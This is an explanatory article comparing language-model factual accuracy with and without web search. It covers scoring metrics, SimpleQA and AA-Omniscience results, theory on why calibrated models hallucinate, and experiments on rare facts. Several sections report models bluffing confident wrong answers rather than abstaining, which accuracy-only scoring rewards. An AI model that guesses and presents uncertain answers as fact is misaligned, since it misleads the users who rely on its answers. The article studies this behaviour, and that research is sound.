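# How reliable are language models with web search, compared with models answering from memory?

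## The two ways of answering and how they are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, and many of the facts in those documents leave a trace in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models like this, and people often ask them factual questions, such as when a singer was born or who sits on the town council. A model can answer from its parameters alone, or it can first look for the answer on the web or in documents someone has given it. How much looking things up improves the answer depends on the question, the model and, to a surprising degree, how the answers are scored.

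### Answering from memory

A model answers from memory when it receives only the question, with no search tool or accompanying text. Researchers also call this "closed-book" or "parametric" answering. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term "closed-book" by analogy with exams that students take from memory, unlike open-book exams, where they can look things up as a system with access to a library can.

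The strongest version of their model, Google's T5, scored 42.8% on one set of questions drawn from web searches, against 42.4% for the best system that looked answers up. On another set it trailed, 35.2% to 41.5%. Roberts and colleagues also noted that a closed-book model doesn't show where an answer came from, and that it produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. Such a model also lacks information about events after its training cutoff, the date past which its training documents contain little or nothing.

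### An answer with search, step by step

The large providers now offer built-in search, a tool that a developer switches on and the model then operates. According to OpenAI's developer documentation and Google's guide to search with Gemini, the model decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude, gives more specific criteria. Claude searches when a request concerns recent events, current prices, or people and organizations whose details might have changed, and it answers directly when the request draws on established facts. By those rules, a question about a town's current mayor should trigger a search, but one about its mayor in 1995 might not. Developers can also instruct the model to search more or less often, and they have some reason to limit searches because Anthropic charges $10 per thousand, plus the cost of the text the model reads.

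This matters for anyone reading test results. "Search on" means that the model could search, not that it did, and some of the answers in a search-on test may come straight from memory. (One of OpenAI's older interfaces avoids the ambiguity, because its search model consults the web before every answer.)

If the model decides to search, it writes a query as text in a set format, and software outside the model runs it. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked when Claude Shannon was born and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". In Google's example, the model is asked who won Euro 2024 and writes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". A harder case is a local official with a common name, where a query that leaves out the town may bring back pages about somebody else. Anthropic says a model typically searches one to three times for a single fact and ten or more times for research that compares several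 people or things.

The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, which already narrows the choice of sources considerably. The developer may also have narrowed it by restricting the search to certain sites or blocking others. The model chooses which pages on the list to pursue. OpenAI's tool can run a search, open a page, or find a passage within a page, and OpenAI's reasoning models can revise their searches as they read. A developer can also limit the tool to stored copies of pages instead of the live web, in which case an answer about who holds an office today is only as current as the copy.

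A language model reads search results when the software adds the retrieved text to its input, next to the question. The input can hold only a limited amount of text. Recent versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write a small program that first filters the results and keeps only the passages that look relevant. This saves money, but Claude can't use a passage in its answer if the filter removes it.

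Last, the model composes an answer and attaches citations. In the Shannon example, it gives his birth date and birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia and a quotation from the page. The quotation, which Anthropic caps at 150 characters, covers the dates of Shannon's life and his professions but doesn't mention Petoskey. The town may appear further down the page, but a reader who checks only the quotation has confirmed the birth date and not the birthplace. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. The model also still uses its parameters as it writes, so a sentence in a searched answer can come partly from memory.

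### When someone else supplies the documents

A model can also work from supplied documents, which are texts that someone other than the model chose and put in its input. For example, a user may paste in a report, or a company may build a system that pulls passages from its own archive and adds them to the input. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, tests this separately from search. In one test the model must answer from a supplied document alone, in another it gets a search tool, and in a third it gets neither.

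The separation is useful because finding a good page and reading it faithfully are different skills. A high score with supplied documents is evidence that the model reads faithfully, but not that it would have found the right document by itself. Such scores therefore probably overstate the reliability of any product that has to do its own searching.

### Precision, recall and the rest

Suppose someone asks a model to name all 20 members of a town council. From memory, the model names 12 people, of whom 9 are members. With search, it names 18 people, of whom 17 are members.

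Precision is the share of the model's assertions that are true. It is 9 out of 12, or 75%, from memory and 17 out of 18, or 94%, with search. Recall is the share of the true things asked for that the model gave. It is 9 out of 20, or 45%, from memory and 17 out of 20, or 85%, with search. Recall in this sense doesn't mean remembering, so a model that looked up every name can have high recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low unless both are high. It is 0.56 from memory and 0.89 with search.

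The memory list includes three people who are not on the council and leaves out eleven who are. Anyone who knows the council has 20 seats can tell that the list is incomplete, but nothing in it distinguishes the three wrong names from the nine correct ones.

A model can also abstain by saying that it does not know. Abstaining lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, and it raises precision if the withheld answers would mostly have been wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that F1 handles this trade-off badly. F1 equals twice the number of right answers, divided by the sum of the number of things asked for and the number of answers attempted. Each extra guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the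 current F1. In the invented council example, if the model that named 12 people from memory fills the other eight seats with guesses and gets three right, its F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.60. But its precision drops from 75% to 60%, and its list now contains eight false names instead of three.

A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers closes the loophole. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. With a penalty of nine, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 could do that. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgment. A small one is enough for someone who wants a rough list to check by hand, but a newspaper about to print the names needs a larger one.

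A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as it claims to be. For example, about 75 of every 100 answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it, though answers given with higher confidence tended to be right more often. They also asked a model the same question 100 times. The more often its most frequent answer came up, the more likely that answer was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the accuracy, which made it a better guide to the model's reliability than the percentage it stated.

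### How SimpleQA works

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI made these measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions they built for the purpose. The questions include who received a particular engineering award in 2010 and which American station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. SimpleQA has since become a standard test of what models know without search.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write the questions. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. To keep the questions hard, the writers kept only those that drew at least one wrong response from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped questions on which the two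 disagreed. The team also required sources from at least two different websites.

To estimate how many errors remained, the team had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of the answers did not match. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15, the third person had answered 7 incompletely, and 6 contradicted the source that person cited. The other 28, or 2.8% of the sample, pointed to real faults in the questions, which Wei and colleagues round to an error rate of about 3%. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. These errors hardly affect a comparison between models that score 24% and 55%, but they matter a great deal near the top of the scale, where a model that scores 97% may be no less accurate than one that scores 100%.

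The grader is another language model, which compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer can be marked incorrect even if it includes the right one. For example, if the right answer is one footballer, a response that names him but adds that a teammate probably scored too counts as incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

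In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also report wrong reference answers, too many questions about dates, and 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and loosened the grading of numbers. Average scores stayed almost the same, but only because the team also removed many easy questions.

OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions because its models got them wrong, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. SimpleQA also includes only questions whose answers don't change, so it doesn't test questions like "who is the mayor now?", where a model's memory may be out of date.

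### Why one number misleads

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its small models on SimpleQA, both without web access. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and the older o4-mini answered 24%, so o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The table below adds the rest of their results, along with results for the larger GPT-5-thinking from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI reported the figures in the first two rows and the small models' abstention rates; the remaining numbers are calculated from these.

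| SimpleQA without search | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions (recall) | 22% | 24% | 55% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% | 40% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 5% |
| Precision | 46% | 24% | 58% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | 89% |

The two small models have about the same amount of factual knowledge, but o4-mini almost always guesses when it lacks the answer, which accuracy-only scoring encourages, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains on more than half the questions. Three out of four answers from o4-mini are wrong. Haas and colleagues saw the same pattern on their cleaned-up questions, where o4-mini got more right (23% against 17%) but had much lower precision (24% against 43%).

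Abstaining removed most of the cautious model's errors, but with a precision of 46%, it was still wrong slightly more often than right when it did answer.

The larger model, GPT-5-thinking, gave more wrong answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini (40 per hundred questions against 26), but each answer it gave was more likely to be correct. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on whether reliability is measured by the total number of wrong answers or by the chance that a given answer is correct.

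The phrase "hallucination rate" has two common meanings. In its SimpleQA results, the *GPT-5 System Card* uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% for the mini model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides the wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Out of every hundred questions, the mini model answered 26 wrongly and left 52 unanswered, so its rate on this second definition is 26 out of 78, or 33%. GPT-5-thinking's rate on the same definition is 89%, which means that it guessed instead of abstaining on 89% of the questions it did not get right, not that 89% of its answers were false.

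Both definitions are useful. Dividing by all questions measures how often a user gets a false answer. The definition that Jackson and colleagues prefer isolates a model's tendency to bluff, which can be high even when the model knows a lot. In their results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered roughly half of all the questions wrongly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, keeps their definition, and high accuracy still doesn't reliably come with a low hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

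*KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates one of its rates as a share of only attempted answers, which would turn the mini model's 26% into 54%. For tests on longer answers, the *GPT-5 System Card* uses the term to mean the share of individual factual claims that contain an error.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out what search adds, researchers have to change the search setting and leave everything else alone. That means the same model, the same questions, the same grader and the same date, and preferably the same instruction about when to abstain. (Jackson and colleagues tell every model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, which SimpleQA does not do.)

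The difference between a model's memory and search scores on the FACTS tests doesn't measure the value of search, because the two tests use different questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% from memory and 63.9% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. These scores don't show that search does nothing for Gemini or a great deal for Claude. Cheng and colleagues wrote the search questions to be much more involved, such as one that asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. They also removed every search question that a smaller Gemini model could answer from memory.

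How answers are graded can also affect the results. Haas and colleagues cite a model that answered 8,333 when asked for the number of UN volunteers in 2019, where the reference answer was 8,282. This counted as wrong under the old grading rules but counts as right under theirs. Grading is even less reliable for longer answers. When OpenAI had people check its automatic grader's verdicts on individual claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

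Dates matter most in questions about who holds an office. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that automatic grading had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. One of the other answers was to a question about who is the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland. T5 answered James Brokenshire, and the reference answer was Karen Bradley. Both had held the post, and the question didn't include a date.

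Comparing models with each other also requires keeping the search engine fixed. Cheng and colleagues use Brave Search for every model. This is fair to the models, but it is weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them, with their makers' own search tools.

Other kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. Researchers can use theory to predict which facts a model is likely to get wrong, but not how often a particular product will get them wrong. Audits of public assistants record the answers users actually receive, but usually can't show whether a false answer came from a bad page, a misreading or no search at all. A documented false statement about a named person proves that such errors happen and can do harm, but calculating an error rate also requires a count of the true answers. Experiments with readers measure whether people accept an answer and whether citations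 make them more likely to accept it, which can happen even when the answer is false.

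## Why memory fails on some facts and not on others

Language models almost always get Albert Einstein's birthday right. But DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. It had been instructed to answer only if it knew. Kalai uses this example in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which he wrote with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. The two birthdays are equally simple facts, but Einstein's appears in many documents and Kalai's in very few. The paper uses this difference to derive a minimum rate of false answers.

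### From judging statements to producing them

The argument starts with judging whether a statement is valid, a task that looks easier than answering questions. Half of the statements come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

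Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which judges badly must also write badly:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the 1/E threshold and how often the training distribution does.

The proof covers the two mistakes the judge can make. The first is accepting an error, which happens only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/E and so will produce it at least that often. The second is rejecting a valid statement because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/E. Suppose such improbable statements make up 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model then also produces improbable statements 30% of the time. Very few of these can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and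 each improbable one has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of the 30% must be errors. The formula has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

Birthdays show how close this minimum can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

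### The bound for facts without a pattern

Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn, like spelling. A birthday does not. Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts" as questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. For these they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

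N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

Suppose a training set contains a billion statements of birthdays, and 200 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then the singleton rate, s, is 20%. The second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term alone subtracts 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. The paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate in the billion-statement example is at most about 20%, so with enough data the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can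 achieve.

The theorem uses the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many it has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It doesn't imply that models forget the facts they have seen once. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the net, about one in five of the next butterflies should belong to a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of new questions will concern a person whose birthday was not in the data, and a calibrated model has to guess.

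Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked hallucination to singletons, but without questions or "I don't know" answers. The 2025 version allows for both. It still rests on several assumptions:

- Every training statement is true. Real training data contain mistakes, which can only make matters worse.
- Answers follow no pattern, and there is one way to write each fact. The name of a small town's mayor comes close, although the local language narrows the choice.
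- Users ask about things as often as the training data mention them. A survey of every small-town mayor in a country would ask about rare facts far more often than that, and the error rate could then be well above s.
- The model is close to calibrated, so that δ is small.

The last assumption is reasonable for a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. If δ were not near zero, the model could improve its predictions by scaling a group of its probabilities up or down, and ordinary training would make that adjustment. But before companies release a model as an assistant, they train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which can undo the calibration.

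A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

According to the paper, the general link between judging answers and producing them also holds for models with search. But the bound based on the singleton rate applies to models whose only source is their training sample. Once a page naming the mayor is in the model's input, the number of times that name appeared in training no longer sets the minimum error rate.

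### When a guess pays

If abstaining avoids the errors, why do models guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. They consider a test that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 to 75% (the paper misprints this one as 2). With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess is worth making. Even a random birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring a point, while an honest "I don't know" has none.

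The four researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that test-makers keep these benchmarks but add the threshold to each question, to specify how confident a model should be before it answers. This would also matter for models with search, because scoring without a penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing whenever a search finds no clear answer.

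The arithmetic is sound, but it's harder to show that benchmarks caused the models to guess, because that depends on how companies choose and train their models. The leading developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess.

The best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' results page lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A lack of knowledge hardly explains Astra's high rate, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly.

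How much Astra's habit of guessing matters again depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The test's net score effectively adds one point for each right answer and deducts one point for each wrong one. Claude Fable 5.1 has 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered roughly 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini therefore ranks higher when wrong answers are penalized this way, even though Claude answers more questions correctly.

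Knowing facts and knowing one's limits are separate abilities, and the second may be easier for a model that knows less. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori by saying it doesn't know, while a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Counting how often a fact appeared

The theory predicts that models will have trouble with rare facts, which researchers had observed before the theory was worked out. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study by Kandpal and colleagues (2023) for the finding that models struggle with facts that appear only sparsely in training data. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, a set of questions labelled by how popular their subjects are. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking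 without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) still uses PopQA to build a test of rare knowledge.

PopQA measures popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are only a proxy for how often a subject appears in a model's training data. A politician involved in a scandal last week may have many page views but few mentions in that data. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count the mentions.

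Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, got around this by studying nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they searched the collection for the 100 most promising pages and kept those containing the answer. A language model then read the text around the answer to check that the page answered the question. This removed many coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions Rihanna but is unrelated to the Justin Bieber song in the question. They found that 66% of the Google questions and 71% of the Wikipedia ones had an answer in the training data.

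One of the larger models was right about 1% of the time on questions whose answers were not in the data. On the other questions, accuracy rose with the number of pages that contained the answer. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared on more than 50 pages as when it appeared on one to five. For most questions, the answer appeared on no more than 20 pages.

This is a correlation, and questions with frequent answers may also be easier for other reasons. For example, one question asks for the main artery that carries blood from the heart, a fact that is both widely published and closely tied to other things a model learns. But the result agrees with the theory, and it is much more convincing than a result based on page views because it comes from counting real training documents.

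Gu and colleagues then gave the models a passage of about 200 words from the training data, centred on the answer. The table shows accuracy for one model of each size on questions whose answers were in the data. A response counted as right if it contained the expected answer.

| Nanochat model | Google questions, from memory | Google questions, with passage | Wikipedia questions, from memory | Wikipedia questions, with passage |
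|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion parameters | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1.9 billion parameters | 20% | 47% | 11% | 47% |
| 2.2 billion parameters | 25% | 50% | 17% | 51% |

Giving the largest model the right passage doubled its accuracy on one question set and tripled it on the other. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between questions with rare answers and those with frequent ones, but did not close it. Even when given the correct document, models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in their training data, so memory seems to help with reading too.

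The memory columns also show how many errors the singleton bound leaves out. The error-minimizing method in the theory can keep every fact it has seen, whereas the largest nanochat model failed on three out of four Google questions whose answers *were* in its training data. These models are tiny, and their percentages don't carry over to GPT-6.2 or Claude, but they show that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to produce it.

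### Limited storage

Memory fails on some facts partly because a model has limited space. The largest nanochat model has 2.2 billion parameters, which take up about 4.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its training collection takes up 171 gigabytes. The model can't hold all that text, so it has to compress it, and training favours whatever improves its predictions most often. Each mention of a fact shifts the parameters slightly toward reproducing it. A mayor's name that appears once causes one small shift, while millions of other sentences shift the parameters in other directions.

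Gu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to memorize, because its accuracy did not rise with frequency. That may be so, but the model also got only 2% right when it was given 200 words of text containing the answer, so we can learn little from its results about how many facts fit in half a billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues at Meta provide better evidence. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on a small group of Wikipedia articles and tested it on the articles' contents. When they added other articles to make the group 16 times as large, the model's accuracy on the original ones fell substantially. The larger group was still less than 2% of Wikipedia.

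A change in training largely fixed this apparent shortage of storage. The team raised the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and mixed in more general web text. The model then recovered its accuracy on the original articles, even when they made up only 2.5% of its training material. Storage must have a limit, but this model had not reached it.

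### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also learn a fact stated in one direction and fail to produce it when the question reverses it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2024) that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". Kalai and colleagues include this "reversal curse" among the causes of hallucination they collect from earlier research.

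A model may fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training data state it. Suppose the data include the sentence "The mayor of Ashby is Jane Holt". Training teaches the model to continue "The mayor of Ashby is" with "Jane Holt", but not necessarily to continue "Jane Holt is" with "the mayor of Ashby". The model may then name the mayor correctly when asked who runs Ashby, but invent a career for Jane Holt when asked what she does. This hardly matters for a president or prime minister, because the training data are full of sentences about them in both orders, whereas a local official may appear in only one.

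It is unclear how strongly the newest models show this. Scores on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience can't settle it, because neither test reports how models do when asked for the same fact in both directions. A model's score on a test that asks only who holds each office is weak evidence of how well it can name the office when given the person. Search reduces the problem, because a model with the sentence about Ashby in its input can usually use it to answer questions in either direction.

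### Training rare facts in

Despite these limits, developers can increase how much models remember. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 68% in about a year, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Larger models generally store more, as the nanochat results suggest, and developers can also change how often a fact appears in training.

Lin and colleagues turn one mention of a fact into many, in different words and settings, with a method they call Active Reading. A model receives a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself, putting events on a timeline or linking new facts to familiar ones. It then applies each strategy separately to write new text, which becomes training material.

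The variety matters because simple repetition works badly. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the source Wikipedia articles for 3,449 SimpleQA questions and, separately, on the company filings used in FinanceBench, a set of questions about listed companies. They then asked the questions without the documents and compared the results with those of models that had the right documents in their input.

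| Model and method | SimpleQA questions | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no extra training | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Trained on repeated documents | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 26% | 44% | 18% |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% | 17% |
| Trained with Active Reading (general version) | 63% | 66% | 27% |
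| Trained with Active Reading (told the kind of test) | 66% | 61% | 25% |
| Llama 8B, right documents supplied | 66% | 85% | 44% |
| Llama 70B, right documents supplied | 91% | 92% | 57% |

On the SimpleQA questions, which were chosen to be hard, the trained model answering from memory matched the original 8B model given the right documents. But the original model was poor at finding answers in documents. The larger Llama got 91% with the same documents, 25 points more than the trained model got from memory.

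On FinanceBench, the trained model scored 19 points below even the small reader on questions that mostly require finding a piece of information, and 18 points below it on the whole set. Lin and colleagues think supplied documents keep their advantage when a question also requires reasoning.

The model also had favourable conditions. The study material covered only documents that the test would draw on, about 0.1% of Wikipedia for SimpleQA, and contained 4 billion generated words, or very roughly 700,000 per article. In a larger experiment, the team applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions and was competitive with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

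Active Reading therefore weakens any claim that small models can't learn rare facts. It doesn't conflict with the singleton bound, because it changes the training data on which the bound depends. But it can teach a model only what is in the documents, so an official who takes office after the training cutoff will still be missing from the model's memory.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let the model pick the facts, whereas all the tests so far ask about facts that somebody else picked. GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without search, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on until it had produced about a million. Two other models wrote around 120,000 each.

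To check the results, they took a sample of 2,010 subjects, broke the articles into 20,092 separate claims and compared these with Wikipedia or selected websites. Another language model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide on the evidence. For GPT-5-mini, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were undecided. The demonstration paper calls the sample uniform and random, but the abstract of the main paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026), limits the figure to subjects that Wikipedia covers, which make up only 57% of those the model came up with.

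The share of supported claims fell steadily as the model moved away from its starting point:

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Three links | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Six links | 56% | 1% | 43% |
| Subjects missing from Wikipedia, checked on other sites | 58% | 1% | 42% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error", meaning that outside sources do not cover many of its claims. In one of their examples, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics and could not settle the other six. When they checked other websites, they found support for five of those six.

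That meeting is well documented online, but most obscure subjects are not. If a model invents a birthplace for a little-known councillor, a checker will probably find no page that contradicts it, and the claim will be labelled undecided. The refuted share is therefore close to a minimum for the share of false claims. If the labels are correct, between 1.2% and 31.7% of the claims in the main sample are false, and the study gives no way to narrow that range. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that some of the subjects may not exist.

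Even so, few of the claims were refuted, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the SimpleQA questions it answered. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, but a model writing freely can also stick to what it remembers well. A reader who finds the familiar parts of its article about a politician correct therefore learns little about how accurately it would answer a question about the politician's first term on the town council.

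## The same model tested with search on and off

A model's memory is weakest on facts that its training data rarely mention or that changed after training, so search should help most with those and hardly at all with famous ones. Several teams have tested this by giving the same model the same questions with search on and off. Depending on the test, search makes almost no difference to the model's score or raises it by more than 50 percentage points.

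### Short questions with fixed answers

GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. With web search it gets 95.1% right, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*. They give no source for that number, but it fits with what they report for an older model, GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o made for searching, which reached 90%. OpenAI measured ordinary GPT-4o at 44% without the web. (The GPT-4o comparison is looser, since it involves two versions of the model.)

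SimpleQA suits search unusually well because its questions are hard to answer from memory but have answers on at least two websites. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so 95% is close to the highest possible score, and the test is no longer useful for comparing good search systems.

The 40-point gap therefore applies to hard questions about facts that don't change and are available online. Many of these questions concern public life. Politics is the largest topic in Haas and colleagues' cleaned-up version of the test, with 18% of the questions.

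### Questions about recent news

For newer models, the clearest on/off comparison comes from a company with an interest in the subject. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four models on 1,329 questions about events between May and December 2025. Braintrust offers software for evaluating AI systems, and its page recommends the search tool of another company, You.com. That is a reason for caution about its ranking of search tools, which differed by less than four points. The effect of having any search tool at all was many times larger. (The model makers publish less on this than one might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, compares the new models' error rates with their predecessor's, not with their own when search is off.)

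| Model | No search | Maker's built-in search | You.com search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 81.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | not tested | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | not tested | 79.2% |

When the models answer from memory, the best and worst are 48 points apart. With the same search tool, they are less than six points apart, and GLM-5.2, which could answer almost nothing about these events from memory, does as well as Claude Sonnet 5. A model's rank from memory is therefore a poor predictor of its rank with search. GPT-5.6 Terra could lead without search because its training data run later, but guessing more often would also produce some of that lead.

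Search helped much more with newer events. Without it, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December. With OpenAI's search tool, it scored 79% and 80%, a gain of 15 points on the oldest events and 46 on the newest. Braintrust ran the test in the summer of 2026, when the events were 8 to 16 months old. A model trained a year later would probably show a smaller gap on the same test, even if search worked just as well.

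Even with search, about one answer in five was wrong. Skipped searches explain very few of these errors, because with the built-in tools Claude skipped the search on only 12 questions and GPT on one. Accuracy was about 13 points lower on questions that required combining several facts or doing a calculation than on single-fact questions. A few of the answers marked wrong may be right. One question asks how many seats a Dutch party gained in the 2025 election. In every setup, the model found that the party rose from three seats to seven, a gain of four, but the answer key lists three.

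The questions come from *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built from recent news. In its developers' own results, on a smaller set of questions checked by hand, GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's search scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic's search scored 40%. The developers warn against comparing the scores directly because they couldn't control how much either tool searched. But a gap this wide means that "with search" covers very different products.

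In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five models on 400 multiple-choice questions generated by a language model. Half the questions were about widely known facts, and half were about details in news articles from two days in November 2025, which as far as they know is after all five models' training cutoffs. Every question included the option "not enough information". On the widely known facts, the models scored between 98.5% and 99.5% from memory, which leaves little for search to add. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the two models that used their tools best, searched on only 1% of these questions.

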